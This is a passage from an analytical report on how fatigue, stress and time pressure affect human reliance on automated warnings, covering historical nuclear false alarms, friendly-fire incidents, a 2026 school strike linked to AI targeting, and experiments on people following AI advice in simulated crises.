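The effect of an interruption depends on the task. Staal cites experiments by Speier, Valacich and Vessey in which interruptions improved decisions on simple tasks but worsened decisions on complex ones, especially when the interruptions were frequent or unrelated to the task. A phone call might not hinder an officer logging a routine test launch, but it could do more harm to one working out why two sensors gave conflicting readings.

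Distraction can also affect confidence. In an experiment by Wickens and colleagues, pilots made worse flight decisions on a computer when they also had to do a memory task and heard an annoying tone after each response. Decisions that required recalling facts were poorer than those based on practised procedures, but the pilots made them faster and with more confidence. A warning officer who judged too quickly might likewise report high confidence, and commanders would have no reason to suspect that the judgement was rushed.

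Adding people doesn't remove the problem. In a flight simulator study by Ruffell Smith, 20 three-person airline crews made more errors when their workload rose, and their procedural errors tended to involve poor coordination. Two officers can each assume that the other has checked the raw data.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why people become worse at watching for rare signals. Royal Air Force cadets watched a pointer move round a clock face and reported occasional irregular movements. They missed more of these movements after half an hour. A half-hour rest improved their performance, as did a telephone call, immediate feedback or a dose of amphetamine.

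Psychologists explain this decline in two ways. On the underload theory, a monotonous watch provides too little stimulation, so people turn to other thoughts. On the overload theory, staying attentive is hard work and eventually exhausts them. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, suggest that both can be right, because having too little to do causes passive fatigue and sustained effort causes active fatigue. Mackworth's telephone call helped the cadets, which suggests underload because the call gave them something new to attend to, but rest also helped, and either theory can explain that.

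Chong and Baldwin's review is mainly about driving, but they suggest it may also apply to radar operators. In one study they cite, people supervising an automated car in a simulator reported more mind wandering by the end, and their reactions tended to slow. Telling a crew to concentrate harder might not help, because in research that Staal describes, people who heard extra instructions to pay attention during a watch rated it as more demanding and stressful.

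Mind wandering, or thinking about something unrelated to the task, took up between 24 and 60 per cent of people's time in the studies that Gouraud and colleagues review. In a flight simulator, pilots' minds wandered more when automation did more of the flying and they did not interact with it. The automation gave them time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about other things.

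Operators whose minds wander can lose situation awareness, which includes noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. According to one theory, a small lapse in noticing makes later events harder to understand and less able to hold the operator's attention, which leads to more lapses. A warning officer might see every alert and still not know that one satellite had been producing odd readings for the past hour. That officer would have little basis for questioning the software's interpretation.

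Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of US aviation incident reports in which 77 per cent of suspected cases of overreliance involved a probable lapse of vigilance. This supports a link between the two, but analysts already know that the crew missed something, which makes it easy to infer that the crew wasn't paying attention.

### Taking over when automation fails

An operator with a poor understanding of the situation may struggle when automation stops working. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. Half had automation that only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, leaving them to decide which pairs would come too close. The other half had automation that resolved these conflicts itself by moving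 one of the aircraft.

Over three half-hour sessions, both kinds of automation handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six, which the students had to notice and resolve by hand. Every three minutes, the researchers paused the task and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation from 1 to 10.

Students with the more automated system resolved about as many of the missed conflicts as the others, but took 12 seconds longer. They also trusted their automation more. They reported no less fatigue, and their workload was only slightly lower, a difference that chance could explain. For a warning crew, a 12-second delay would use about 7 per cent of its three minutes.

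Changes in a student's own ratings helped predict whether they would resolve the next missed conflict. The table shows what these relationships imply for a student who normally resolved 80 per cent of missed conflicts.

| One-point rise above the student's own average | Change in the odds of resolving a missed conflict | Chance of success, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Divided by 1.75 | 70% |
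| Fatigue | Divided by 1.40 | 74% |
| Trust in the automation | Multiplied by 1.36 | 84% |

The trust result is surprising because one might expect trusting operators to check less. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students' trust may have risen as they learned to predict when the automation would fail. If so, trust could help an operator supervise an aid when it comes from experience of the aid's particular weaknesses, but might not when it comes only from a long run without failures.

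The findings are not yet consistent enough for a commander to use such ratings to decide who should take over from a machine. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, rising trust made students slower to resolve conflicts missed by the more automated system, and workload had no effect. Neither finding held in 2025, when the researchers also found no good evidence that workload, fatigue or trust mattered more with one kind of automation than with the other.

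The students' job was not truly monotonous either. They handled aircraft throughout, and the automation missed a conflict about every 15 minutes, which gave them good reason to keep checking. An operator whose system had worked for years would have less reason to check and less practice at taking over.

### Years of quiet, then minutes of overload

Nuclear duty is unusual in that long monotony can give way to sudden stress. A warning officer who worked 150 shifts a year and saw six to 20 launches per shift would see 900 to 3,000 real launches a year, none of them a nuclear attack. Missile crews have even less to respond to, and many people further along the chain meet a nuclear alert only in exercises. A single real alert could then require all of them to act within minutes.

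After quiet years, a crew may not understand well how its software fails and may have had little practice working without it. When an alert arrives, the officers have to rebuild their understanding of events while answering calls and preparing a report. Fear may narrow their attention and make them settle on an explanation early. The software offers them both an account of events and an explanation, so they have several reasons to accept its conclusion.

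Long experience without an attack could also make the crew doubt the alert. This doubt protects against false alarms, but it could be dangerous if the software wrongly classified a real attack as harmless, because its answer would match what the crew already believed.

Aviation has a similar sequence on a smaller scale. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a review of research on skilled pilots, describes emergencies in which pilots must correctly carry out procedures they have rarely practised, often with a high workload, little time and ambiguous indications. Airline pilots can learn from previous emergencies of the same kind, but no warning crew has ever handled a large nuclear attack.

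### What happens when conditions combine

In a naval simulation by Entin and Serfaty (1990), participants faced a choice close to a warning crew's, between raw data and someone else's conclusion. As Staal describes it, they had to decide whether submarines were friendly or hostile while short of time and occupied with a second task. For a cost, they could get a raw sensor reading or the opinion of a human consultant who had already interpreted the data. They tended to prefer the consultant when the decision was difficult, particularly as time pressure and workload increased.

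That preference may be reasonable, since an expert's opinion can be more informative than a raw reading. But it suggests that people under combined pressures may stop checking independently because interpreting data takes too much effort. A decision aid also spares them that effort, though the experiment did not show whether people would treat software as they treated the human consultant.

| Conditions | What researchers tested | Result |
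|---|---|---|
| Time pressure and a second task | Entin and Serfaty's naval simulation | Stronger preference for an interpreted opinion |
| Stress and a financial incentive | McGuire and Bernkopf's AI partners | Slowest decisions, especially when rejecting reliable advice |
| Early morning and a difficult extra task | Clegg and colleagues' multitask exercise | More missed warning lights |
| Financial loss and time pressure | Haduong and Smith tested each separately | Combined effect unknown |
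| Sleep loss and a short deadline, with an aid | Not tested in these experiments | Unknown |
| Sleep loss and acute stress, with an aid | Not tested in these experiments | Unknown |
| A long quiet watch, then sudden overload, with an aid | Not tested in these experiments | Unknown |

*The Effect of Automated Agents on Individual Performance Under Induced Stress* combined time pressure with distracting sounds. People working alongside automated agents focused on immediate concerns and found it hard to consider several options. The agents did the same task as the participants instead of advising them, so the result is more about attention than reliance.

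Haduong and Smith note that several sources of stress can add up, strengthen one another or partly cancel out. One reason they can strengthen one another is that people often have some slack. Suppose a rested crew needs two minutes to check a warning and has three. If fatigue slowed the crew by 16 per cent, as in the Berlin experiment on sleep loss, the check would take 2 minutes 19 seconds. If a rested crew took a 50-second phone call, it would take 2 minutes 50 seconds. Either crew would finish in time, but a tired crew that took the call would need 3 minutes 9 seconds and would have to report before completing the check. Separate experiments on fatigue and interruptions could therefore find no skipped checks even if the combination caused them. Clegg and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which early-morning participants missed more warning lights only when another task was difficult.

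Conditions can also offset each other. Mackworth's telephone call helped bored cadets, although a call can disrupt someone doing a complex task. In one noise study that Staal reviews, unpredictable loud bursts improved performance on a long watch, perhaps by making people more alert. A nuclear alarm might similarly make a bored crew more alert but push an already frightened one past the point where more alertness helps.

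Some conditions cause others, so adding their effects would count the same problem twice. Stressed students in Doroc and colleagues' study felt more rushed, and students in Griffiths and colleagues' study tended to feel more fatigued when their workload was higher. In the air traffic study, multiplying the effects of one-point rises in workload and fatigue gives a drop from an 80 per cent chance of success to 62 per cent. But the researchers estimated the two effects in separate models, so each estimate may already include part of the other, and the true combined drop could be smaller.

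Testing every combination of time pressure, sleep loss and acute stress would take a large experiment with eight conditions. In the Berlin experiment, 16 people in each condition saw the aid's one wrong diagnosis. Even with groups that small, eight conditions would require 128 people, each contributing a single response to bad advice. Researchers could use fewer people if the aid failed more often, but participants would then stop treating it like a system that had worked for years.

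## Real alarms and engagements under pressure

Official inquiries and declassified records describe several occasions when military crews had only minutes to judge an alarm or a radar contact, often at night or in combat. Fatigue, fear and distraction occurred together, so the records cannot show how much each one mattered. The records are better evidence of what information people had and how they used it. American officers rejected false warnings of a nuclear attack after finding that other data contradicted them. In later conflicts, Patriot missile crews accepted false labels for friendly aircraft and shot them down, and the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner after misreading a system that was working correctly.

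| Event | What the system reported | Time | Conditions | Contrary evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | A mass Soviet missile attack | 6 to 8 minutes to judge it false | Accounts disagree on the hour | Satellites and radars showed nothing | No attack; fighters and a command plane had taken off |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200, then over 2,000 missiles | About half an hour in all | Middle of the night | No sensor readings; displays disagreed | No attack; bombers had started engines |
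| Soviet warning centre, 26 September 1983 | Five US missiles | A few minutes | Night shift, tense relations | Implausibly small attack | Reported as a false alarm |
| USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Under 4 minutes | In a gun battle | The ship's own display | Fired; 290 people died |
| Patriot battery, 23 March 2003 | An incoming missile, in fact a British jet | About 1 minute | Early in a war, poor communications | Little that the crew could see | Fired; 2 people died |

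### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

At the time, NORAD passed its warnings to other command posts, including the Pentagon war room and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and silo-based missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate inquiry (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of emergency conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers discussed puzzling data. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. A missile attack conference, which nobody had ever convened, would have brought in the president.

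On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack passed from a test into NORAD's live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, and within a minute officers there had noticed that it did not match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, while the radars had detected nothing and the warning satellites, which were working normally, showed no launches.

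Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD made its assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Accounts disagree about the nuclear forces' alert level. Brown told Carter that no one had raised it, while the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

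A faulty chip caused the alarms of 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own staff saw nothing wrong because their screens received data by another route, and they had no display of the messages they were sending.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) describes a false alarm that began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. At six minutes, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. At 12 minutes, the Pentagon's display, which had been blank, showed 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly already landed.

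According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. SAC's duty officer had started the engines because his instructions were to alert the crews on any indication of attack. An observer judging reliance only by SAC's actions would have thought that its officers believed the warning.

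Procedure also prolonged the incident after people had stopped believing there was an attack. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But a conference at that level automatically triggered other preparations. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

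The same fault returned at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and SAC started its engines again. The two alerts allow a rare comparison between night and day because the false data and the initial response were the same. The afternoon alert lasted 17 minutes, compared with 33 for the night alert, but the officers had seen the error three days earlier, so the difference can't be attributed to their being more awake.

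In two other alarms from this period, sensors had detected real objects. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a 4 a.m. call on 3 October 1979, when one of three West Coast radars reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* says that William Odom, a White House military aide, found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. In March 1980, a Soviet training launch briefly seemed to threaten an area that included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers determined that the missiles had come down in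 the Soviet Union.

The best-known story from these years concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, a former member of his staff, who heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke him at three in the morning to report that about 250 missiles had been launched at the United States, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate. A minute before he planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say other warning systems had detected nothing.

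Gates's account is usually linked to the November 1979 alarm, but Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980. The June date better fits the hour of the call and the jump in the count from 200 to more than 2,000. The story is second-hand in either case. If it is accurate, a man woken from sleep and sitting alone did not doubt the number he was given, and reports from other sensors later changed his mind.

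### Petrov's account of 1983

The Soviet alarm is much less well documented. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at a satellite warning centre near Moscow when the system reported one missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

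Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, also described the alarm in the 1990s, but the reasons for Petrov's decision are known only from Petrov himself. In interviews years later, he said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The radars could not have seen the missiles for some minutes, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence of a false alarm when he first reported. He also said he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false.

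Petrov may have remembered his reasons accurately, or he may have partly worked them out afterwards. Historians have no public log or recording to check his account against. Popular versions also overstate his role. His job was to assess the warning and report it, not to launch missiles, and his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation if he had called the attack real. Still, his case is the closest historical example of a tired officer alone with a machine that reported high confidence, and researchers have since modelled an experiment on it.

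### A correct display, misread

USS Vincennes had Aegis, a system that tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to officers in a control room. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the crew shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The official US investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's recollections with the data that Aegis had recorded.

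The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but one operator had announced a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably picked it up from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still pointed there. Other crew members then reported that the climbing aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up.

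Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possibly hostile aircraft and deciding to fire. His ship was turning sharply and one of its guns had jammed. The aircraft had not answered repeated radio warnings, and intelligence reports had led the crew to expect an attack around that weekend. Someone in the control room suggested that it might be an airliner. An operator had checked a timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

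Fogarty's investigation concluded that stress and fixation on the task had probably led crew members to unconsciously distort data to fit the attack they expected, which it called "scenario fulfilment". This resembles the attentional tunnelling found in stress research, although here people seem to have reported evidence that did not exist as well as overlooking real evidence.

Aegis had not identified the aircraft as a fighter, so the crew's error was not overreliance. They would have done better to believe the system's altitude reading, but this was not the usual kind of underreliance either, because the officers thought they were following the data. The mistake was easier to make because the large displays did not show altitude, and someone had to compare successive figures on a small screen to see whether an aircraft was climbing. The commander of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, had been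 tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

Rogers needed someone to read the altitude again and tell him the figure, which would have taken a few seconds. The general lesson that people should trust machines less under stress would therefore be wrong for this case.

### Wrong labels, accepted

The Patriot losses are clearer examples of overreliance. Patriot is a US system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies each object it tracks, partly by its speed and path. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet returning to base. The software labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply, probably because of a fault on the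 Tornado, and fired, killing both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they depended on a neighbouring battery for contact with headquarters. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile.

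The crew did check, but the check was poor because neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with failed equipment would have replied. In the earlier calculation, this is a high *f* (the share of false alarms that survive a check) rather than a high *c* (the share that people accept without checking). Telling the crew to check more often would not have helped much without a better way to check.

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot after the system labelled the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews had learned to trust the software. Operating this way suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war the Patriots engaged nine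 ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Army later changed how it trained its crews.

Neither the British board nor the task force treated fatigue as a main cause. A short deadline, a mistaken label and weak contrary evidence were enough to cause the error.

### What is known about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles struck a primary school in the southern city of Minab. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a count of at least 156 dead, 120 of them children. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible. The Pentagon had not released a final report by mid-October, so the public information about the causes comes from leaks.

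The leaks are most consistent about the use of old data. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, which US forces were attacking. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the relevant computer systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN sources who said senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

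AI's role is less certain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and supports decisions, to identify important targets and help choose weapons. Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports show that AI was widely used in the campaign, but not that it chose the school.

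The most direct claim is Bloomberg's report, carried in The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, that Pentagon investigators found over-reliance on AI had contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. It is not publicly known whether officers accepted an AI recommendation that a check would have overturned, or whether the AI and the officers both relied on the same outdated record. In the second case, a careful officer who compared the recommendation with that record would have found that they agreed. A recent image of the site would have provided an independent check.

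### What stopped the nuclear false alarms

Officials at the time gave most of the credit to people. Brown told Carter that those involved had acted responsibly and that the system let human judgement override a computer's mistakes. Hart and Goldwater also concluded that people had correctly evaluated the bad data, and denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". GAO's assessment is compatible with Hart and Goldwater's, because starting a bomber's engines is a premature reaction but is still many steps from an attack.

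Another reading is that the officers were right because independent sensors contradicted the display and because no crisis gave them a reason to expect an attack. Brown's own evidence supports the point about sensors. The false attack in November 1979 was a test scenario designed to resemble a real one. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that operators saw signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and silos. Officers needed the satellites and radars to reject it, because experience and common sense would not have been enough.

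People still had to interpret the sensor data. In 1979, fighters took off even though the satellites showed no launches. Someone had to establish that the satellites were working, and then decide that the lack of detections meant there was no attack. In June 1980, officers could also see that the numbers made no sense. Judgement and sensors therefore both help explain how the American alarms were resolved. The officers judged well because some of their information came from sources other than the faulty computer.

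Petrov's case is the best evidence for human judgement, because the false signal came from the satellites themselves and radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. However, the evidence about his judgement is weaker than in any other case. His main stated reason for doubting the alarm was that five missiles were too few, which would not have applied if the satellites had shown five hundred.

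The claim about the absence of a crisis is harder to test. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have reacted more strongly to the alarms in 1979 or 1980 if US-Soviet relations had been worse or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. That is plausible, because people who expect an attack need less evidence to believe in one. Relations were already deteriorating, but the two countries were not in a direct military confrontation.

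Petrov's alarm came at a tense time in 1983, so calm relations cannot explain the outcome. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a 1990 report in which a US presidential advisory board concluded that Washington might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" in 1983. Petrov's superiors may have been unusually ready to believe in an American attack, but they did not act on the alarm. Still, 1983 was not a crisis like that of 1962, when both sides' forces faced each other and an attack was expected within days.

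None of these alarms combined a realistic-looking large attack, a sensor fault and an acute crisis. In November 1979 the attack looked realistic, but working sensors helped show that the alarm was false, while in 1983 a sensor was at fault and the odd look of the attack was the clue. An officer facing all three conditions would have neither clue, at least until a different type of sensor could report.

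One alert can also set off another. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to fly and think an attack was coming. A US official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. A second source of evidence would then seem to confirm a threat that the false alarm had created.

### Why a few cases cannot give a rate

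The fact that no alarm has led to a launch doesn't establish that people catch nearly all such errors. From January 1979 to June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, American officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences. None ended in a nuclear launch. The highest failure rate consistent with that record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, depends on which conferences count as tests of judgement.

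| What counts as a test | Number | Launches | Highest failure rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every missile display conference | 3,850 | 0 | 0.08% |
| Those about possible threats | 147 | 0 | 2% |
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 | 0 | 53% |

The smallest figure is reassuring only because it includes thousands of events that no one was likely to mistake for an attack. The largest is so high that we can learn almost nothing from it. All three were also calculated as if the events were independent and equally difficult, although one faulty chip caused several of the alarms.

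The list of known alarms is incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by its computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen estimated two or three a year. A six-second alarm on 28 May 1980 was not made public until 2012. In 1985, GAO found that false events were still occurring. Much less is known about alarms in the Soviet Union and other nuclear states.

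Engagements such as those of the Vincennes and the Patriots are known because people died, while a crew that holds its fire after a wrong label is seldom investigated. In 2003 the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five hit the wrong target. But the Defense Science Board's task force estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, which would make mistaken engagements extremely rare. Both calculations are correct, but neither gives the chance that a crew shown a wrong label will accept it.

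The nuclear record contains only false alarms, so officers who dismissed every warning without looking would have been right every time, just like officers who checked each one carefully. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" at the command posts after officers had decided that the June data were wrong. They asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data, and no event since has tested this.

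## Simulated nuclear and military decisions with AI advice

Real nuclear alarms are too few and too varied to show how often people accept a machine's false warning. Simulations let researchers give many people the same warning, with and without AI advice, and compare their decisions. In one experiment modelled on Petrov's alarm, participants were more than three times as likely to order a nuclear strike when an AI with a perfect record wrongly warned of an attack. Other studies, using non-nuclear military tasks, suggest that people's response to advice depends partly on how well they can do the task themselves. None of these studies varied fatigue or isolated the effect of time pressure.

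### A false warning of a North Korean attack

For an undergraduate thesis, a student put 113 people in a position like Petrov's, with a computer that reported a likely attack and other data that suggested otherwise. Participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they read 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch, and decided whether to order a preemptive strike. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis, or about four seconds per indicator if they only read.

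One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from a language model trained on military data but actually manipulated by the student. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI was right every time for one of these two groups, but for the other it made one obvious mistake, giving a very high risk for a crisis that was not dangerous.

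In the fifth crisis, the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a preemptive strike, although the indicators did not suggest a high risk.

| Group | Ordered a strike in the fifth crisis | Number of people implied |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had always been right | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The group sizes in the last column are the only ones that fit both the percentages and the total of 113. The AI with a perfect record raised the strike rate by about 23 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 41 points. The advice probably made people more likely to strike, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the groups were small. The other two groups had similar results, but their true strike rates could still differ by up to about 13 points in either direction.

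The AI seems to have changed people's beliefs as well as their decisions. Participants whose AI had always been right gave higher estimates of the risk. These estimates predicted their decisions well, and participants tended to order a strike once their estimate passed about 61 per cent. The AI's estimate of 67 per cent was just above that point, so someone who adopted it would probably have ordered a strike. An AI estimate of 55 per cent might have led to far fewer strikes, even if people had trusted it just as much.

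Four correct answers were also a weak reason to trust the AI. An aid that was right only 80 per cent of the time would have about a 41 per cent chance of getting four in a row right. The AI's assessment was not independent evidence of an attack, because it drew on the same 25 indicators that participants could read.

The group that had seen the AI fail was much less willing to follow its false warning. Researchers are interested in such exposure as a training method. But the experiment included no crisis in which the AI correctly warned of an attack while the indicators looked calm, so it can't show whether the earlier failure taught people to judge the advice better or simply to ignore it.

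The results are a poor guide to how often real officials would make this error. About 68 per cent of participants said they had no relevant expertise, and everyone knew the crises were imaginary. Real decision-makers might take more care because of the stakes. They might also trust an AI more after months of good results, or find its reasoning harder to check if it used thousands of indicators. The decision also differed from Petrov's, since his job was to report a warning, not to order a strike.

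No journal version or independent replication of the experiment seems to have appeared. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment does not test time pressure. No group received the same false warning from a person, so the effect may come from confident advice in general rather than from AI.

### Advice from an AI or a human analyst

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compared AI and human advisers on a simpler military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They gave a first answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

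The researchers also told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still being tested. When the adviser was described as well tested, participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst, but when it was described as still in testing, they changed them more often for the AI. People in this survey did not consistently defer more to machines than to other people, so some of the extra strikes in the North Korea experiment might also have occurred with a human adviser.

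Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who perform this poorly have good reason to follow an adviser they believe to be competent. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score.

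Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI, their experience with it and how much they had heard about it. With AI advice, the predicted rate of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those with somewhat higher scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers suggest that people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little are overconfident in it, and people who know a lot use it more appropriately.

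The rate at which people changed their answers is weak evidence for that explanation because it combines good changes with bad ones. The share of changes that corrected a mistake supports it better. Among people who had done poorly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background were corrections, and the other half replaced a right answer with a wrong one. For those with the most AI background, nearly 70 per cent were corrections.

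### Cadets and civilians

Members of the public do not staff warning centres, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent.

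Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the civilians changed theirs.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and AI training may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before AI chatbots became widely used, while the cadets took part in 2025. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Military training doesn't guarantee low overreliance, since the trained naval operators in the sonar experiment accepted about 27 per cent of wrong cues even when rested.

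The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make underreliance much more common than overreliance. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include cadets who were right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. The cadets received AI advice in about 44 per cent of some 1,180 easier trials, or roughly 520. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, although the AI would have disagreed with the cadet's first answer in only about half of them.

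The same problem makes overreliance look less common than it was, because wrong advice can mislead only someone who was already right. If participants were as accurate in these trials as in practice, wrong advice overturned roughly 10 per cent of the cadets' right answers and 35 per cent of the civilians'. On this rough estimate, the cadets' advantage was larger than the published percentages suggest. The study provides little evidence on whether the two groups differed in underreliance.

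### A simulated crisis with policy experts

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop run by the European Leadership Network, a security-policy organisation. The participants included strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They worked in groups, going through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times.

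In the first round, the groups had diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussions. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added automated warnings that showed where bias might affect a decision but did not recommend what to do.

Participants in the workshop said that people tended to accept an AI's output when it agreed with what they already thought and to disregard it when it didn't. One said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." Participants also thought that people who were unsure of themselves might rely on the AI whatever it recommended.

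Selective trust would be dangerous in a warning centre. An officer who expected an attack might accept a false warning with little thought, then treat the AI's agreement as extra evidence. An officer who expected peace might dismiss a true warning. Counting how often officers followed the AI would not reveal the problem, because the two errors could cancel out in the total.

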